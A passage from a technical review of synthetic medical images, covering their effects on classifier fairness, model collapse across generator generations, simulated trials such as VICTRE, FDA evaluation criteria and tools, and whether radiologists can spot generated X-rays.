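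Other studies suggest that developers can easily add too many generated images. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), the benefit peaked at 10% extra synthetic images, both for the team's own patients and for outside ones. Adding 4,000 generated X-rays to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement in a study by He and colleagues. In Thalhammer and colleagues' study, a half-synthetic training set did slightly worse than an all-real one (0.865 against 0.872).

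Some reported gains are not evidence of better performance on real patients. *CytoDiff* (2025) describes synthetic images of blood cells, including rare types for which a test set would have had only three or four real images. Because there were so few, the researchers added synthetic images to the test set, and a classifier could score well by recognising the generator's style.

### Gains for under-represented groups

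The best-known evidence on fairness comes from a Google study, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained classifiers on real and generated images for three tasks: finding breast cancer in tissue slides, reading chest X-rays and diagnosing skin conditions. They then tested the classifiers on real patients from other hospitals or countries. For chest X-rays, the average AUROC at an outside institution rose by 5.2% and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. They could measure the racial gap only on patients from the original source, where it shrank by 31.7%.

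The effect was larger for skin images. When the real training set had at most 100 images from the less common sex, adding generated images raised the share of dangerous skin cancers that the model detected in Australian patients by 63.5%. But the generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian images, which were not used to train the ordinary classifier, so part of the improvement may come from those real images.

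The measured benefit of generated images depends heavily on the baseline. On the tissue slides, a classifier trained with generated images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate at an unseen hospital than one trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with the colour changes alone. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that ordinary image augmentation, meaning small alterations to real images, improves fairness. A company that compares its synthetic images with unaltered real ones may therefore be crediting them with gains that ordinary augmentation could achieve at much lower cost.

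Researchers have since built generators that take a patient's age, sex and race as part of the prompt. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports smaller gaps between demographic groups after adding generated X-rays for groups that had few real ones. Moroianu and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with an abnormality whom the classifier labels healthy. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups by age and sex fell from 43 percentage points to 35 on the Stanford X-rays, and from 61 to 52 on those from Boston. These are real improvements, but a 52-point gap should still concern any hospital.

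Other results from the same experiment were weaker. In Boston, the AUROC gap among the eight groups defined by sex and race stayed at 0.149. AUROC there improved significantly for every group except Asian women, and Asian patients had the fewest source scans.

A smaller gap between groups isn't always better for patients. On the Spanish X-rays, AUROC improved in all eight groups by age and sex, yet the gap grew from 0.295 to 0.315 because some groups gained more than others. A developer could also close a gap by making the model worse for the other groups. An evaluation should therefore check how well the model works for each group before comparing groups.

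An imaging model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. According to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, imaging models use signs of a patient's demographic group as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Removing those shortcuts made the models fairer at the original site, but not when the patients and conditions changed.

### Where the benefit comes from

Part of the benefit is simple arithmetic. A classifier learns by reducing its average error over the training set, which is roughly

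$$R=\sum_g \pi_g R_g$$

where $R_g$ is the error for group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the images. Asian patients made up 3.7% of RoentGen-v2's real training X-rays, so a classifier trained on those could do badly on them and barely raise its average error. They make up 17% of the synthetic set, where the same mistakes cost much more.

A developer could get this effect without a generator by showing the classifier each real X-ray of an Asian patient several times. When Ktena and colleagues repeated images this way in their skin data, the gap narrowed only slightly, and generated images narrowed it more.

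The generator adds new combinations of features found in the archive. An archive may have hundreds of X-rays of collapsed lungs but only two from Asian women. If a collapsed lung looks much the same in everyone, the generator can combine what it learned about collapsed lungs from other patients with what it learned about Asian women's chests to produce useful images of collapsed lungs in Asian women.

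Generating new combinations of disease and patient traits can also remove a misleading correlation from the training data. If most of the older patients in an archive have heart failure, a classifier may treat signs of age as signs of heart failure and miss the disease in a younger woman. RoentGen-v2's prompts vary race and sex for each report, so neither predicts the disease in the prompts any longer. The generator may still depict the disease differently in each group.

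There is a limit to all of this. Let $\theta$ stand for how pneumonia looks in Asian women, $D$ for everything the generator learned from and $S$ for the images it produces. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that

$$I(\theta;S)\le I(\theta;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A classifier may learn more easily from the many generated X-rays of Asian patients than from the few real ones behind them. But if pneumonia has an unusual appearance in some Asian women and none of them is in the generator's training data, no number of generated images will supply it.

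### False links and missing disease

Generators can also create the misleading links that developers want to remove. Peng and colleagues found that Nano Banana, when asked for an ultrasound of an older person's carotid artery (the main artery in the neck), could add large plaques or a severe narrowing that nobody had requested. A model trained on such images could learn to treat age as a sign of disease. It might then raise false alarms in healthy older people and miss a dangerous narrowing in a 45-year-old. The researchers recommend prompts that explicitly exclude the unwanted findings.

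Synthetic images still improved results for small age groups in their ultrasound experiment, which used a model that estimates a person's age. After they added synthetic images for people aged 44 and under and for those aged 60 and over, the AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.777 in the younger group and from 0.790 to 0.814 in the older one. When they instead replaced 240 real images with synthetic ones, the overall score hardly changed, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the larger training set.

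In a similar experiment on body mass index (BMI), the researchers showed experts 50 pairs of generated images and asked which person had the higher BMI. The experts were right 18 times, wrong 16 times and unable to tell 16 times. Yet adding these images modestly improved a model that predicts BMI. An improved score therefore doesn't prove that the images show what the developer asked for.

The opposite failure is an image that lacks the disease named in its label, such as a clear chest X-ray labelled "pneumonia". When Moroianu and colleagues ran existing disease-detection software on RoentGen-v2's output, it scored an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real X-rays. Some of the generated X-rays probably lacked the finding in their prompt or showed it unclearly. *CRAFT* warns that even a small fraction of such images can mislead a classifier trained on them, and its method for fine-tuning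 generators reduced the share of poorly matched images by 5.5 to 34.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Checking generated images for the patient's apparent demographic group can also introduce bias. When software screened RoentGen-v2's output, nearly all the prompts it rejected failed because the image did not match the requested race. The software kept the images it recognised as typical of each group. Patients who look less typical may therefore be even rarer in the synthetic set than in the archive of real images.

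A synthetic dataset with balanced labels can also contain unbalanced images. When Ibrahim and colleagues ran age-recognition software on their synthetic CT slices, it picked the requested age group out of five only 33% to 37% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The software may have been poor at judging age from a CT slice. If it wasn't, a set with equal numbers of slices labelled "under 20" and "over 80" was much less balanced than it looked.

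*AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, concludes that synthetic data can reduce or amplify bias, and that nobody has clearly established when each happens. It adds that there are very few prospective clinical studies of models trained on synthetic data.

### When generators learn from generators

The problems above can arise with one generator trained on real scans. Training new generators on the output of old ones adds the risk of model collapse, in which each round of training loses some of the variety in the original scans. Rare features tend to disappear first.

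Chance alone can remove a rare finding. Suppose 2 of 5,000 source scans show an unusual fracture, and a generator reproduces every finding at exactly the rate at which it occurred. The chance that its own 5,000 images include no such fracture is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{5000}\right)^{5000}\approx 0.135$$

or about 14%. If another generator then trains only on those images, and so on, the chance that the fracture has disappeared after four rounds is about 47%. Once it has gone, no later generator can bring it back. Real generators also tend to favour common appearances, which speeds up the loss.

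He and colleagues tested this on medical images. They trained a generator on 5,534 real chest X-rays, then trained each new generator only on the previous one's output, for four generations. A standard measure of how far the images differ from real ones rose from 22.9 to 115.9. Enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, both common in the archive, stayed fairly stable, while consolidation and pneumonia declined markedly. The share of women fell from 47% to 31%, and the patients' ages clustered around 60.

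The experiment was harsher than normal practice because the later generators were trained without any real scans. The researchers also used software to recognise the diseases, and it may have missed some because the images had become less clear. The abstract's most alarming figure, a 40% false reassurance rate, comes from models that write radiology reports and doesn't apply to generated images.

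Using half real images in each generation kept the balance of men and women close to the original, but the patients' ages still drifted, even with 75% real images. Simply generating more images did not help, and the share of men rose to 74%. Filtering out poor images made a training set with 25% real scans almost as good for image quality as an unfiltered one with 50%.

Research outside medicine doesn't give a safe proportion of synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share can cause model collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that collapse can persist when developers mix in real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work in which developers avoided collapse by keeping all the original data and adding each new batch of synthetic data to it. These results come from different training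 set-ups, so a hospital shouldn't treat any one ratio as a rule, but it can keep its original scans and use them every time it trains a new generator.

### What STANDING Together asks of a dataset

STANDING Together is an international project on bias in the datasets behind medical AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The recommendations are not legally binding, unlike Article 10 of the EU's AI Act.

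Under the recommendations, people who compile a dataset should document who is in it and what its limitations are. Those who use the dataset should look for ways it could disadvantage particular groups and then reduce the harm. Alderman and colleagues say the recommendations should prompt inquiry and not serve as a checklist. They regard missing information about a dataset's limitations as a limitation in itself.

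The recommendations cover health datasets used to develop, evaluate or monitor medical AI, so they could apply to a collection of generated X-rays. But the project was a response to problems in real patient data, such as groups who struggle to reach a hospital, records that omit ethnicity, and unequal care. A generated collection inherits all of these problems from its source scans and can also hide them.

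A table of only RoentGen-v2's synthetic images would list 97,903 X-rays of Asian patients and make the dataset look diverse. To meet the aim of the recommendations by Alderman and colleagues, the table would also need to include the 2,452 real X-rays those images were derived from and, ideally, the number of patients. Alderman and colleagues also warn about datasets that leave out people who don't fit the main categories. RoentGen-v2's developers excluded everyone whose recorded race or ethnicity was not Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, so the generator had no source scans from anyone else.

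### A comparison for one group of patients

Suppose a company claims that generated X-rays make its pneumonia detector better for Asian women. It would need to train at least three versions of the detector:

1. One trained on real X-rays, with ordinary augmentation and extra repeats of those from Asian women.
2. One trained on the same real X-rays plus generated ones in the archive's usual mix of patients.
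3. One trained on the same real X-rays plus an equal number of generated ones, with far more Asian women among them.

If the second version beats the first, generated images help in general. If the third beats the second, the extra images of Asian women help too. All three need the same design, amount of training and tuning effort, and the company should train each several times from different random starting points. It should also train a version with additional real X-rays of Asian women if it can get them, because collecting those might be a better use of its money.

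The test patients should be real Asian women, with and without pneumonia, from hospitals that supplied no training data, and their scans must not have been used to build the generator or the detector. The company should choose in advance the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, a version of the detector could find more pneumonia just by raising more alarms. The company should then report missed cases, false alarms and calibration separately for these women and for everyone else.

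The number of patients is likely to be the hardest part. Suppose the first version finds 80% of pneumonia cases in Asian women and the third finds 85%, because it catches 8% of cases that the first misses and misses 3% that the first catches. If $b=0.08$ and $c=0.03$, the number of Asian women with pneumonia needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

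$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}\approx 340$$

A test with 30 such patients would probably miss the improvement. The company would probably have to recruit enough of them through several hospitals.

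## Can generated images replace patient scans in validation?

To prove that its pneumonia detector works for Asian women, a company might need X-rays from about 340 Asian women with pneumonia, from several hospitals. An image generator could quickly produce that many. Using generated X-rays instead of patients' scans to validate the detector would be riskier than using them to train it, because no later test would catch the mistakes before the device went on sale.

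Suppose the detector recognises obvious pneumonia but misses the faint, early kind, and the generator produces only obvious pneumonia. The detector will find nearly every case in the generated test set, because the set lacks the cases it would miss. Generated X-rays can also be so odd that a good detector fails on them. That wastes money, but the company has more reason to investigate a bad score than a good one.

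### The argument from scarcity

The best case for synthetic testing comes from FDA scientists who work on physics-based simulation. Aldo Badano, who directs the agency's imaging and software reliability division, told radiologists at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 annual meeting that however many patient images there are, "it will not be enough to test all the promising algorithms", Allyn reported. By July 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,247, more than three-quarters of them related to radiology.

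The number of real scans a test could require supports Badano's argument. A test of breast-cancer software might cover four levels of breast density, up to three sizes of mass, three densities of mass and five radiation doses. FDA scientists built a simulated dataset along these lines with 150 workable combinations. Testing each combination on 50 real mammograms would take 7,500 mammograms, many of them showing uncommon combinations. It would also be unethical to X-ray the same woman at five doses to compare the results.

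Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In the talk that Innolitics published, Sizikova described simulated skin photographs in which her team could add hair to a lesion or darken the surrounding skin without changing anything else. Software that outlines lesions did worse with hair and with darker skin. Collections of real photographs have almost none of the labels needed for this comparison.

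The shortage of patient images is a good argument that developers need other data as well, but it doesn't show that simulated images are accurate. Badano spoke of complementing patient data and called synthetic data one potential solution.

### A breast-imaging trial with no patients

VICTRE, the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation, was an ambitious attempt to check a simulation against patients. It compared digital mammography, which takes a flat X-ray of the compressed breast, with tomosynthesis, in which a computer combines X-rays from a range of angles into slices.

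A manufacturer had already compared the two in people to support an application to the FDA. That trial had 326 women, each imaged both ways, and 31 radiologists. It took about four years. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, repeated it in software:

1. A program grew 2,986 virtual breasts, with randomly placed fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels, in four classes of density.
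2. Other software compressed them and inserted lesions into about two-thirds. The lesions were spiky masses 5 mm across and clusters of five calcium specks.
3. A simulation tracked X-rays through each breast and into a digital copy of the manufacturer's machine.
4. Thirty computer readers, each trained on 100 pairs of images with and without a lesion, scored the results.

The trial used no human data, so the FDA's ethics board did not have to review it. These are the AUROCs from both trials:

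| Lesions | Trial | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Human | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| All | Simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| Masses | Human | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Masses | Simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Calcifications | Human | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |
| Calcifications | Simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |

On the main question, the simulation favoured tomosynthesis by a similar amount to the human trial. Badano and colleagues conclude that the simulated data would have led to a similar regulatory decision.

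But the simulation got the individual scores wrong. It put mammography 0.083 too high and tomosynthesis 0.099 too high, and the comparison survived because the two errors nearly cancelled. Write $A_M$ and $A_T$ for the real AUROCs of mammography and tomosynthesis, and $b_M$ and $b_T$ for the simulation's errors. The simulated gain is then

$$(A_T+b_T)-(A_M+b_M)=(A_T-A_M)+(b_T-b_M)$$

so only the difference between the errors matters. A simulation can therefore be a fair judge of which machine is better while being a poor guide to how good either one is. A regulator deciding whether a pneumonia detector is safe usually needs to know how good it is.

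For calcifications, the errors did not cancel. The simulation overestimated mammography's performance by 0.175 and tomosynthesis's by 0.249, so it showed a gain from tomosynthesis where the human trial showed a loss. The human result was imprecise, with a plausible range from about −0.110 to +0.016, so tomosynthesis may not be worse at finding calcifications. Still, the simulated gain of 0.027 lies outside that range. Badano and colleagues describe the two trials as consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications in both, but a company that tested only calcifications would have got opposite answers from the two trials.

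One explanation they offer is that virtual patients don't move, so tiny specks may look sharper than they would in a real woman. They also point out that the human trial counted any lesion with a calcified part as a calcification, and gave its radiologists two views of each breast instead of one. The simulated readers also had an easier job because, as *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains, they knew the shape and position of the possible lesion in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole breast. Every mass in the simulated trial had the same shape.

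The team had adjusted the lesions beforehand until simulated mammography scored about as well as it had in published studies, so that score was partly set in advance. They did not look at how tomosynthesis performed until they had finished developing the models, which makes its gain over mammography closer to a real prediction.

VICTRE took 1.75 years and, by the team's estimate, used a third of the resources of the human trial. It spared hundreds of women a second dose of radiation. The team still presents in silico trials as a complement to human ones. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (2024) notes that a trial comparing the same two technologies in more than 100,000 patients was under way.

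### Simulated mammograms as a test for AI

VICTRE tested imaging machines, and *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) used the same software to test AI. Its dataset, M-SYNTH, contains about 45,000 simulated mammograms made from 1,200 digital breasts and covers the 150 combinations of breast, mass and dose described above.

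The team trained neural networks to detect whether a mammogram contained a mass. When they trained and tested the networks on M-SYNTH, larger and denser masses were easier to find, and dense breasts were generally the hardest to read. Changing the radiation dose made little difference. They then trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the simulated ones. Its scores were lower overall but varied with the size and density of the mass in much the same way.

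A radiologist would expect these patterns, which is reassuring about the simulation but weaker evidence that M-SYNTH would expose a fault nobody expected. Each test also used only 50 images. If half of them contained a mass, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the tests could show broad trends but not small differences between groups.

A comparison of the same network's performance on matched real and simulated images is missing. An audience member at Sizikova's talk asked whether a model trained on real cases would perform the same on matched synthetic and real test images. Sizikova said that it did not in the breast project, where the simulated mammograms were clearly distinct from real ones and still needed work, such as added calcifications. FDA scientists and others have kept building such datasets, and *T-SYNTH* (2025) describes another simulated set of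 breast images.

The FDA lists both VICTRE and M-SYNTH in its catalogue of regulatory science tools, but this doesn't appear to mean that it has approved them for use as evidence. Badano described these tools as voluntary aids for the early stages of research and development. According to Sizikova, they don't replace the other tools the agency uses to review devices.

### Seven criteria for a synthetic dataset

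A developer who wants to use synthetic test images needs some way of checking them. Seven FDA-proposed criteria, all starting with C, appear in Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*. The group published a second paper on them in August 2026. The criteria cover text and tables as well as images. Here is how they might apply to a test set of generated chest X-rays:

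| Criterion | What it asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Do the images match patient images statistically? | The lungs are brighter than in real X-rays |
| Coverage | Do they span the variety found in patients? | Every patient has a large, obvious pneumonia |
| Constraint | Do they obey anatomy and other known limits? | A pacemaker sits outside the chest |
| Completeness | Do they come with the information the task requires? | Nobody recorded which lung has the disease |
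| Compliance | Do they meet privacy, format and other requirements? | The set contains a replica |
| Comprehension | Can a user understand how someone made them? | The developer won't name the source archive |
| Consistency | Does quality hold up across groups and over time? | X-rays of older women are less accurate than those of younger men |

Congruence is close to what most researchers mean by fidelity. Zamzmi and colleagues treat it as a necessary first step but warn against pursuing it alone. The criteria can conflict. A generator that copied its source scans exactly would have perfect congruence but very poor compliance. A generator tuned for more variety might improve its coverage by producing anatomically impossible chests.

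Physics-based simulations tend to do well on comprehension because researchers set details such as tumour size or radiation dose themselves and can record them. Diffusion models are harder to interpret because the factors that shape their images are encoded across millions of parameters.

For a test set, coverage and consistency probably matter most. A set of high-quality, anatomically correct X-rays will overstate a detector's accuracy if it leaves out the difficult cases. If the images are accurate for men but poor for women, a fair detector could look biased, or a biased one fair.

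Meeting all seven criteria would not prove that a dataset suits a particular test. Zamzmi and colleagues' proposed scorecard has separate sections for performance in a stated task and expert review. They also suggest combining several measures into one score for each criterion and setting thresholds. For example, if patient data had 80% to 85% coverage, a synthetic set might be rated good at 80% and low below 70%. These numbers are illustrative and have no clinical basis.

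### The ScoreCard toolkit

In November 2026, FDA staff released the ScoreCard Toolkit, software that measures most of the criteria. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit and reports tests on three kinds of image. The software turns each image into a list of features, such as brightness or texture, then compares the synthetic images with a set of patient images.

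Its measure for the constraint criterion is the constraint violation rate, the share of synthetic images that break at least one rule. For $N$ images and $K$ rules, let $v_{ik}$ be 1 if image $i$ breaks rule $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is then

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(v_{i1},\dots,v_{iK})}{N}$$ Taking the maximum means that an image counts once, however many rules it breaks.

Suppose a developer checks 200 generated mammograms against three rules. Six images show more than one nipple, four have an impossible outline and five have a mass that extends outside the breast. If three of the images break two rules each, the 15 violations come from 12 images, so 6% of the set breaks at least one rule. No single rule has a violation rate above 3%, so reporting the rules separately could make the set look better than it is.

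Kahaki and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on synthetic pathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope. They counted a violation when a feature, such as brightness, fell outside the range seen in the patient images. They report violation rates of about 1% to 5% for individual features, but the share of images with at least one violation could be higher. Software that checks only those ranges could also pass an image of a breast with two nipples if its brightness and texture were ordinary.

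The pathology test compared two versions of a generator. Images from the coarsely trained version had an overlap of only 0.23 with the patient images, on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, the overlap rose to 0.65. But the test used only 16 patient images, and some of the resemblance was built in because the generator worked from outlines of the cell nuclei in those same images. The toolkit also showed that about 44% of the synthetic set's accompanying information was missing, against 12% for the patient set, a problem that a similarity score would not have detected.

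For mammography, the team compared images from two generators with 3,775 images from American patients. A diffusion model trained on Swedish mammograms reached an overlap of 0.76, while a GAN trained on Vietnamese ones reached 0.41. Kahaki and colleagues suggest that regional differences may explain the GAN images' lack of variety. The generators also differed in design, however, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

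The head CT results support simulation the least. The team took one detailed digital head, varied the arteries at the base of the brain, and simulated 1,000 scans with contrast dye and 1,000 without. They compared both sets with 1,800 real scans of patients who had received dye. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated scans with dye scored 0.032. Those without dye scored close to zero, which is less surprising because all the real patients had received it. Both sets covered only a small part of the variation among patients.

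A likely reason is that the real scans came from many people and from five manufacturers' machines, with slices ranging from under half a millimetre to over a centimetre thick. The score used only average brightness, so it is weak evidence of whether the simulated arteries had realistic shapes. A developer might still use these scans to check whether software works on an unusual arrangement of arteries, but it would be hard to justify using them to estimate how often the software would find an aneurysm in ordinary patients.

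Kahaki and colleagues did not test any clinical AI model on the images, so nobody yet knows whether a good ScoreCard result predicts a trustworthy test, a question they are still studying. They reasonably set no pass marks, because an acceptable score depends on the image, the features and the intended use, and they don't combine the measures into a total. The toolkit doesn't measure compliance, so whoever supplies the data remains responsible for privacy and other legal duties. The paper states that its findings don't necessarily represent the FDA's official position, so a company can't present a good scorecard as evidence of the agency's approval.

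### Why realistic images can make a bad test

Most developers rely on simpler measures. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a neural network trained on everyday photographs to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then compares the average and the spread of those numbers in the real and synthetic sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

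Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages for real and synthetic images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_s$ describe how the numbers vary together. A lower score is better, and two identical sets score zero.

The FID formula does not use labels. If a developer took a set of X-rays with an FID of zero and swapped the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy", the FID would still be zero, but a test on that set would count correct diagnoses as wrong and wrong ones as correct.

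FID also changes very little when mistakes are rare. Suppose an image can be summed up in one number, and a fault such as a second nipple shifts that number by one standard deviation. If every synthetic image had the fault, the FID would be 1. If one image in 100 had it, the FID would be about 0.0001. Zamzmi and colleagues show synthetic mammograms with several nipples and chest X-rays with misplaced pacemakers, all from sets that do well on FID and similar measures. Replicas of source scans also score well, because these measures are based on resemblance to those scans.

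Researchers outside the FDA have similar doubts. *medigan*, which describes a library of ready-made medical image generators, reports that FID and a related measure, the Inception Score, are often of limited use in medical imaging. The library lets researchers check whether an image quality score correlates with performance on a medical task, which is better than trusting the score outright. The field has not settled on a way to assess image quality, and Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that the 160 studies they reviewed used very different methods.

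Asking radiologists which images are real avoids some of these problems, because a radiologist would notice a misplaced pacemaker. But a radiologist looking at one convincing X-ray can't tell whether the set has too few early cases of pneumonia. The result also depends on which images they are shown. Sizikova asked her audience to tell a synthetic breast lesion from a real one, then admitted that she had cherry-picked the pair.

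A synthetic image can be useful without looking real. M-SYNTH's mammograms look different from real ones, but for a network trained on real mammograms, the same kinds of mass were harder to detect in both. A developer therefore has to show that the images are suitable for the test, whether or not they look real.

### Two hundred patients or 100,000 generated images

A company tests a hypothetical pneumonia detector twice. On real X-rays, it finds 180 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. On generated X-rays, it finds 90,000 of 100,000 cases, also 90%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

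Suppose the detector's true sensitivity in patients is 87%, and the generated cases are slightly too easy. The range from the real test, 86% to 94%, includes the true value, but the range from the generated test, 89.8% to 90.2%, does not.

The trade-off can be written down. If $p$ is the detector's sensitivity on a test set, $n$ is the number of cases and $b$ is the gap between its sensitivity on those images and on patients, then the expected squared error is

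$$b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With 200 representative patients, $b$ is zero and the typical error is about 2.1 points. With 100,000 generated images, the second term is close to zero, so the typical error is about the size of $b$. The generated set therefore gives a better estimate only if $b$ is smaller than about 2.1 points.

To show that, the company has to measure $b$ on real patients' scans. Measuring it to within one point would take about 3,460 pneumonia cases. A company with that many cases could test its detector on them directly, to the same precision, without the generated set. Generated test images can reduce the number of patient scans needed only if a value of $b$ measured once also holds for other detectors.

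### What authorised devices have used

Public records contain little evidence that synthetic images have replaced patients in tests of authorised devices. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on a study of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, about 43% of which lacked published clinical validation data. A few devices had used "phantom images" or computer-generated images that did not come from a real patient, and the researchers judged that these did not technically meet the requirements for clinical validation. A phantom can be a physical object that technicians scan to check a machine, so even these few may include devices whose makers used no generated patient images.

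Phantoms have an accepted role in technical checks. *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation* reports that recent validation studies of FDA-approved software for converting one kind of scan into another rely heavily on phantom measurements. These measurements can show that software processes an image correctly, but not that doctors reach better diagnoses with the result.

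Synthetic images have a clearer place in training than in validation. One FDA device category, for automated processing of radiology images, expressly covers algorithms "trained with clinical and/or artificial data". RegDataLab's *510(k) K241329* repeats this wording in its record of SubtleSYNTH, a Subtle Medical product that the FDA cleared in July 2024. The wording describes the whole category, so it doesn't establish that Subtle Medical trained SubtleSYNTH on artificial data, let alone tested it on any.

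Sizikova said in 2024 that the FDA receives submissions that use synthetic data, often for training. She said she could not answer when asked whether the agency had authorised any device trained with synthetic data. Published summaries often leave out how a company tested its device or how many images it used for training, so some uses of synthetic data may never have become public.

The law also lags behind practice elsewhere. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, which uses cardiology as its example, finds no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patient groups in device evaluation. It adds that in 2025 regulators did not widely accept synthetic data as sufficient evidence on their own and expected confirmation on real data. The paper covers synthetic patients in general rather than scans, but its findings are consistent with Reich and colleagues'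 view that a maker relying on synthetic data alone should provide strong justification.

### Studies that would settle when substitution is sound

Researchers could test whether the gap $b$ stays about the same across detectors by running perhaps 20 pneumonia detectors from different developers on the same real X-rays and the same generated ones. The real X-rays would have to come from patients whose images were not used to develop the detectors or the generator. About 3,500 real cases could serve all 20 detectors, so the cost per detector would be modest.

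For each detector $j$, the researchers would calculate

$$b_j=\text{sensitivity on generated X-rays}-\text{sensitivity on real X-rays}$$

and would care less about the average than about the spread. If every detector scored three points too high on the generated images, a company with a new detector could subtract three points. Suppose instead that the gaps varied with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company could then predict its detector's real sensitivity only to within about 6 points either way, however many images it generated, and would do better with 200 patients. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the margin would be about 2 points and the generated test would win. They should make the same calculation for false alarms, since a detector can improve its sensitivity by raising more of them.

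The researchers should plant faults in some of the 20 detectors. One might miss small patches of pneumonia, another might fail on X-rays from portable machines, and a third might do badly on older women. A useful synthetic test would expose all three. If the faulty detectors scored well, high agreement on the sound ones would provide little reassurance, because regulators need a test mainly to catch devices that don't work.

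Simulations allow a closer comparison. Researchers could scan a physical model of a breast on a real machine, simulate the same scan on a digital copy, and check whether a detector produces the same result on both images. This would test the physics, but not whether the model resembles real breasts. A team could also publish simulated results before those of the matching human trial are known. If correct, they would be more persuasive than VICTRE's, which came after the trial it imitated.

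All of these studies are easiest for common diseases, where companies have the least need for synthetic patients. For a disease with 40 known patients, nobody can measure $b$ directly. The closest substitute is to take a common condition with thousands of scans, train the generator on only 40 of them, and build a synthetic test set from its output. Researchers could then compare detectors' scores on that set with the same detectors' scores on the thousands of scans held back from the generator. If the scores agreed for several conditions that look quite different, a regulator would have some basis for trusting a synthetic test of a rare disease. If they agreed only when the generator was trained on thousands of scans, a company with 40 patients would have to test on those patients and accept a wide margin of error.

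## Labelling and tracing generated images

A company that validates its pneumonia detector on patients' X-rays needs to know that none of them were generated. Anyone can download RoentGen-v2's half a million generated X-rays, and *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* released 20,063 generated neck X-rays. If some of these ended up unlabelled in an archive of patient scans, a detector trained on one generator's images could be tested on images from the same generator. Later generators could also be trained on them, which risks model collapse.

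A generated scan in a patient's record could lead to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have, and one attached to an insurance claim could show a fracture that never happened. Mickael Tordjman, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, warns in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), that hackers could also insert fake images into a hospital's network. There is little evidence so far that any of this happens. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews incidents up to October 2026 and describes real hoaxes in news and business, but its only medical evidence is an experiment with radiologists.

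### Whether radiologists can tell

Six neuroradiologists and two spine surgeons each saw 50 sets of neck X-rays, with one real and three generated images per set. They picked the real one 29.0% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The images were only 256 pixels square, which hides fine detail, and the researchers had already removed those with grossly abnormal anatomy.

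Radiologists have done better on chest X-rays. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) showed 16 radiologists 30 real X-rays and 30 generated by RoentGen, the forerunner of RoentGen-v2. The radiologists classified 80.1% correctly, while six general-purpose AI models scored between 50.0% and 71.7%. The radiologists' pupils also shrank more at the generated X-rays, even in an earlier session when nobody had told them that some were fake. Wong and colleagues see this as an unconscious sign of recognition, but the generated images may have been brighter, which would also make pupils shrink.

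Tordjman led a larger study, with 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of a set that included ChatGPT's images, without being told that any were fake, and only seven noticed. Once they knew, they correctly classified 75% of that set as real or generated, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On a second set, which included chest X-rays generated by RoentGen, they averaged 70%, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Years of experience made no difference. Four AI models scored between 52% and 89% on the RoentGen set. Both generators now have successors, so people may do worse on current images.

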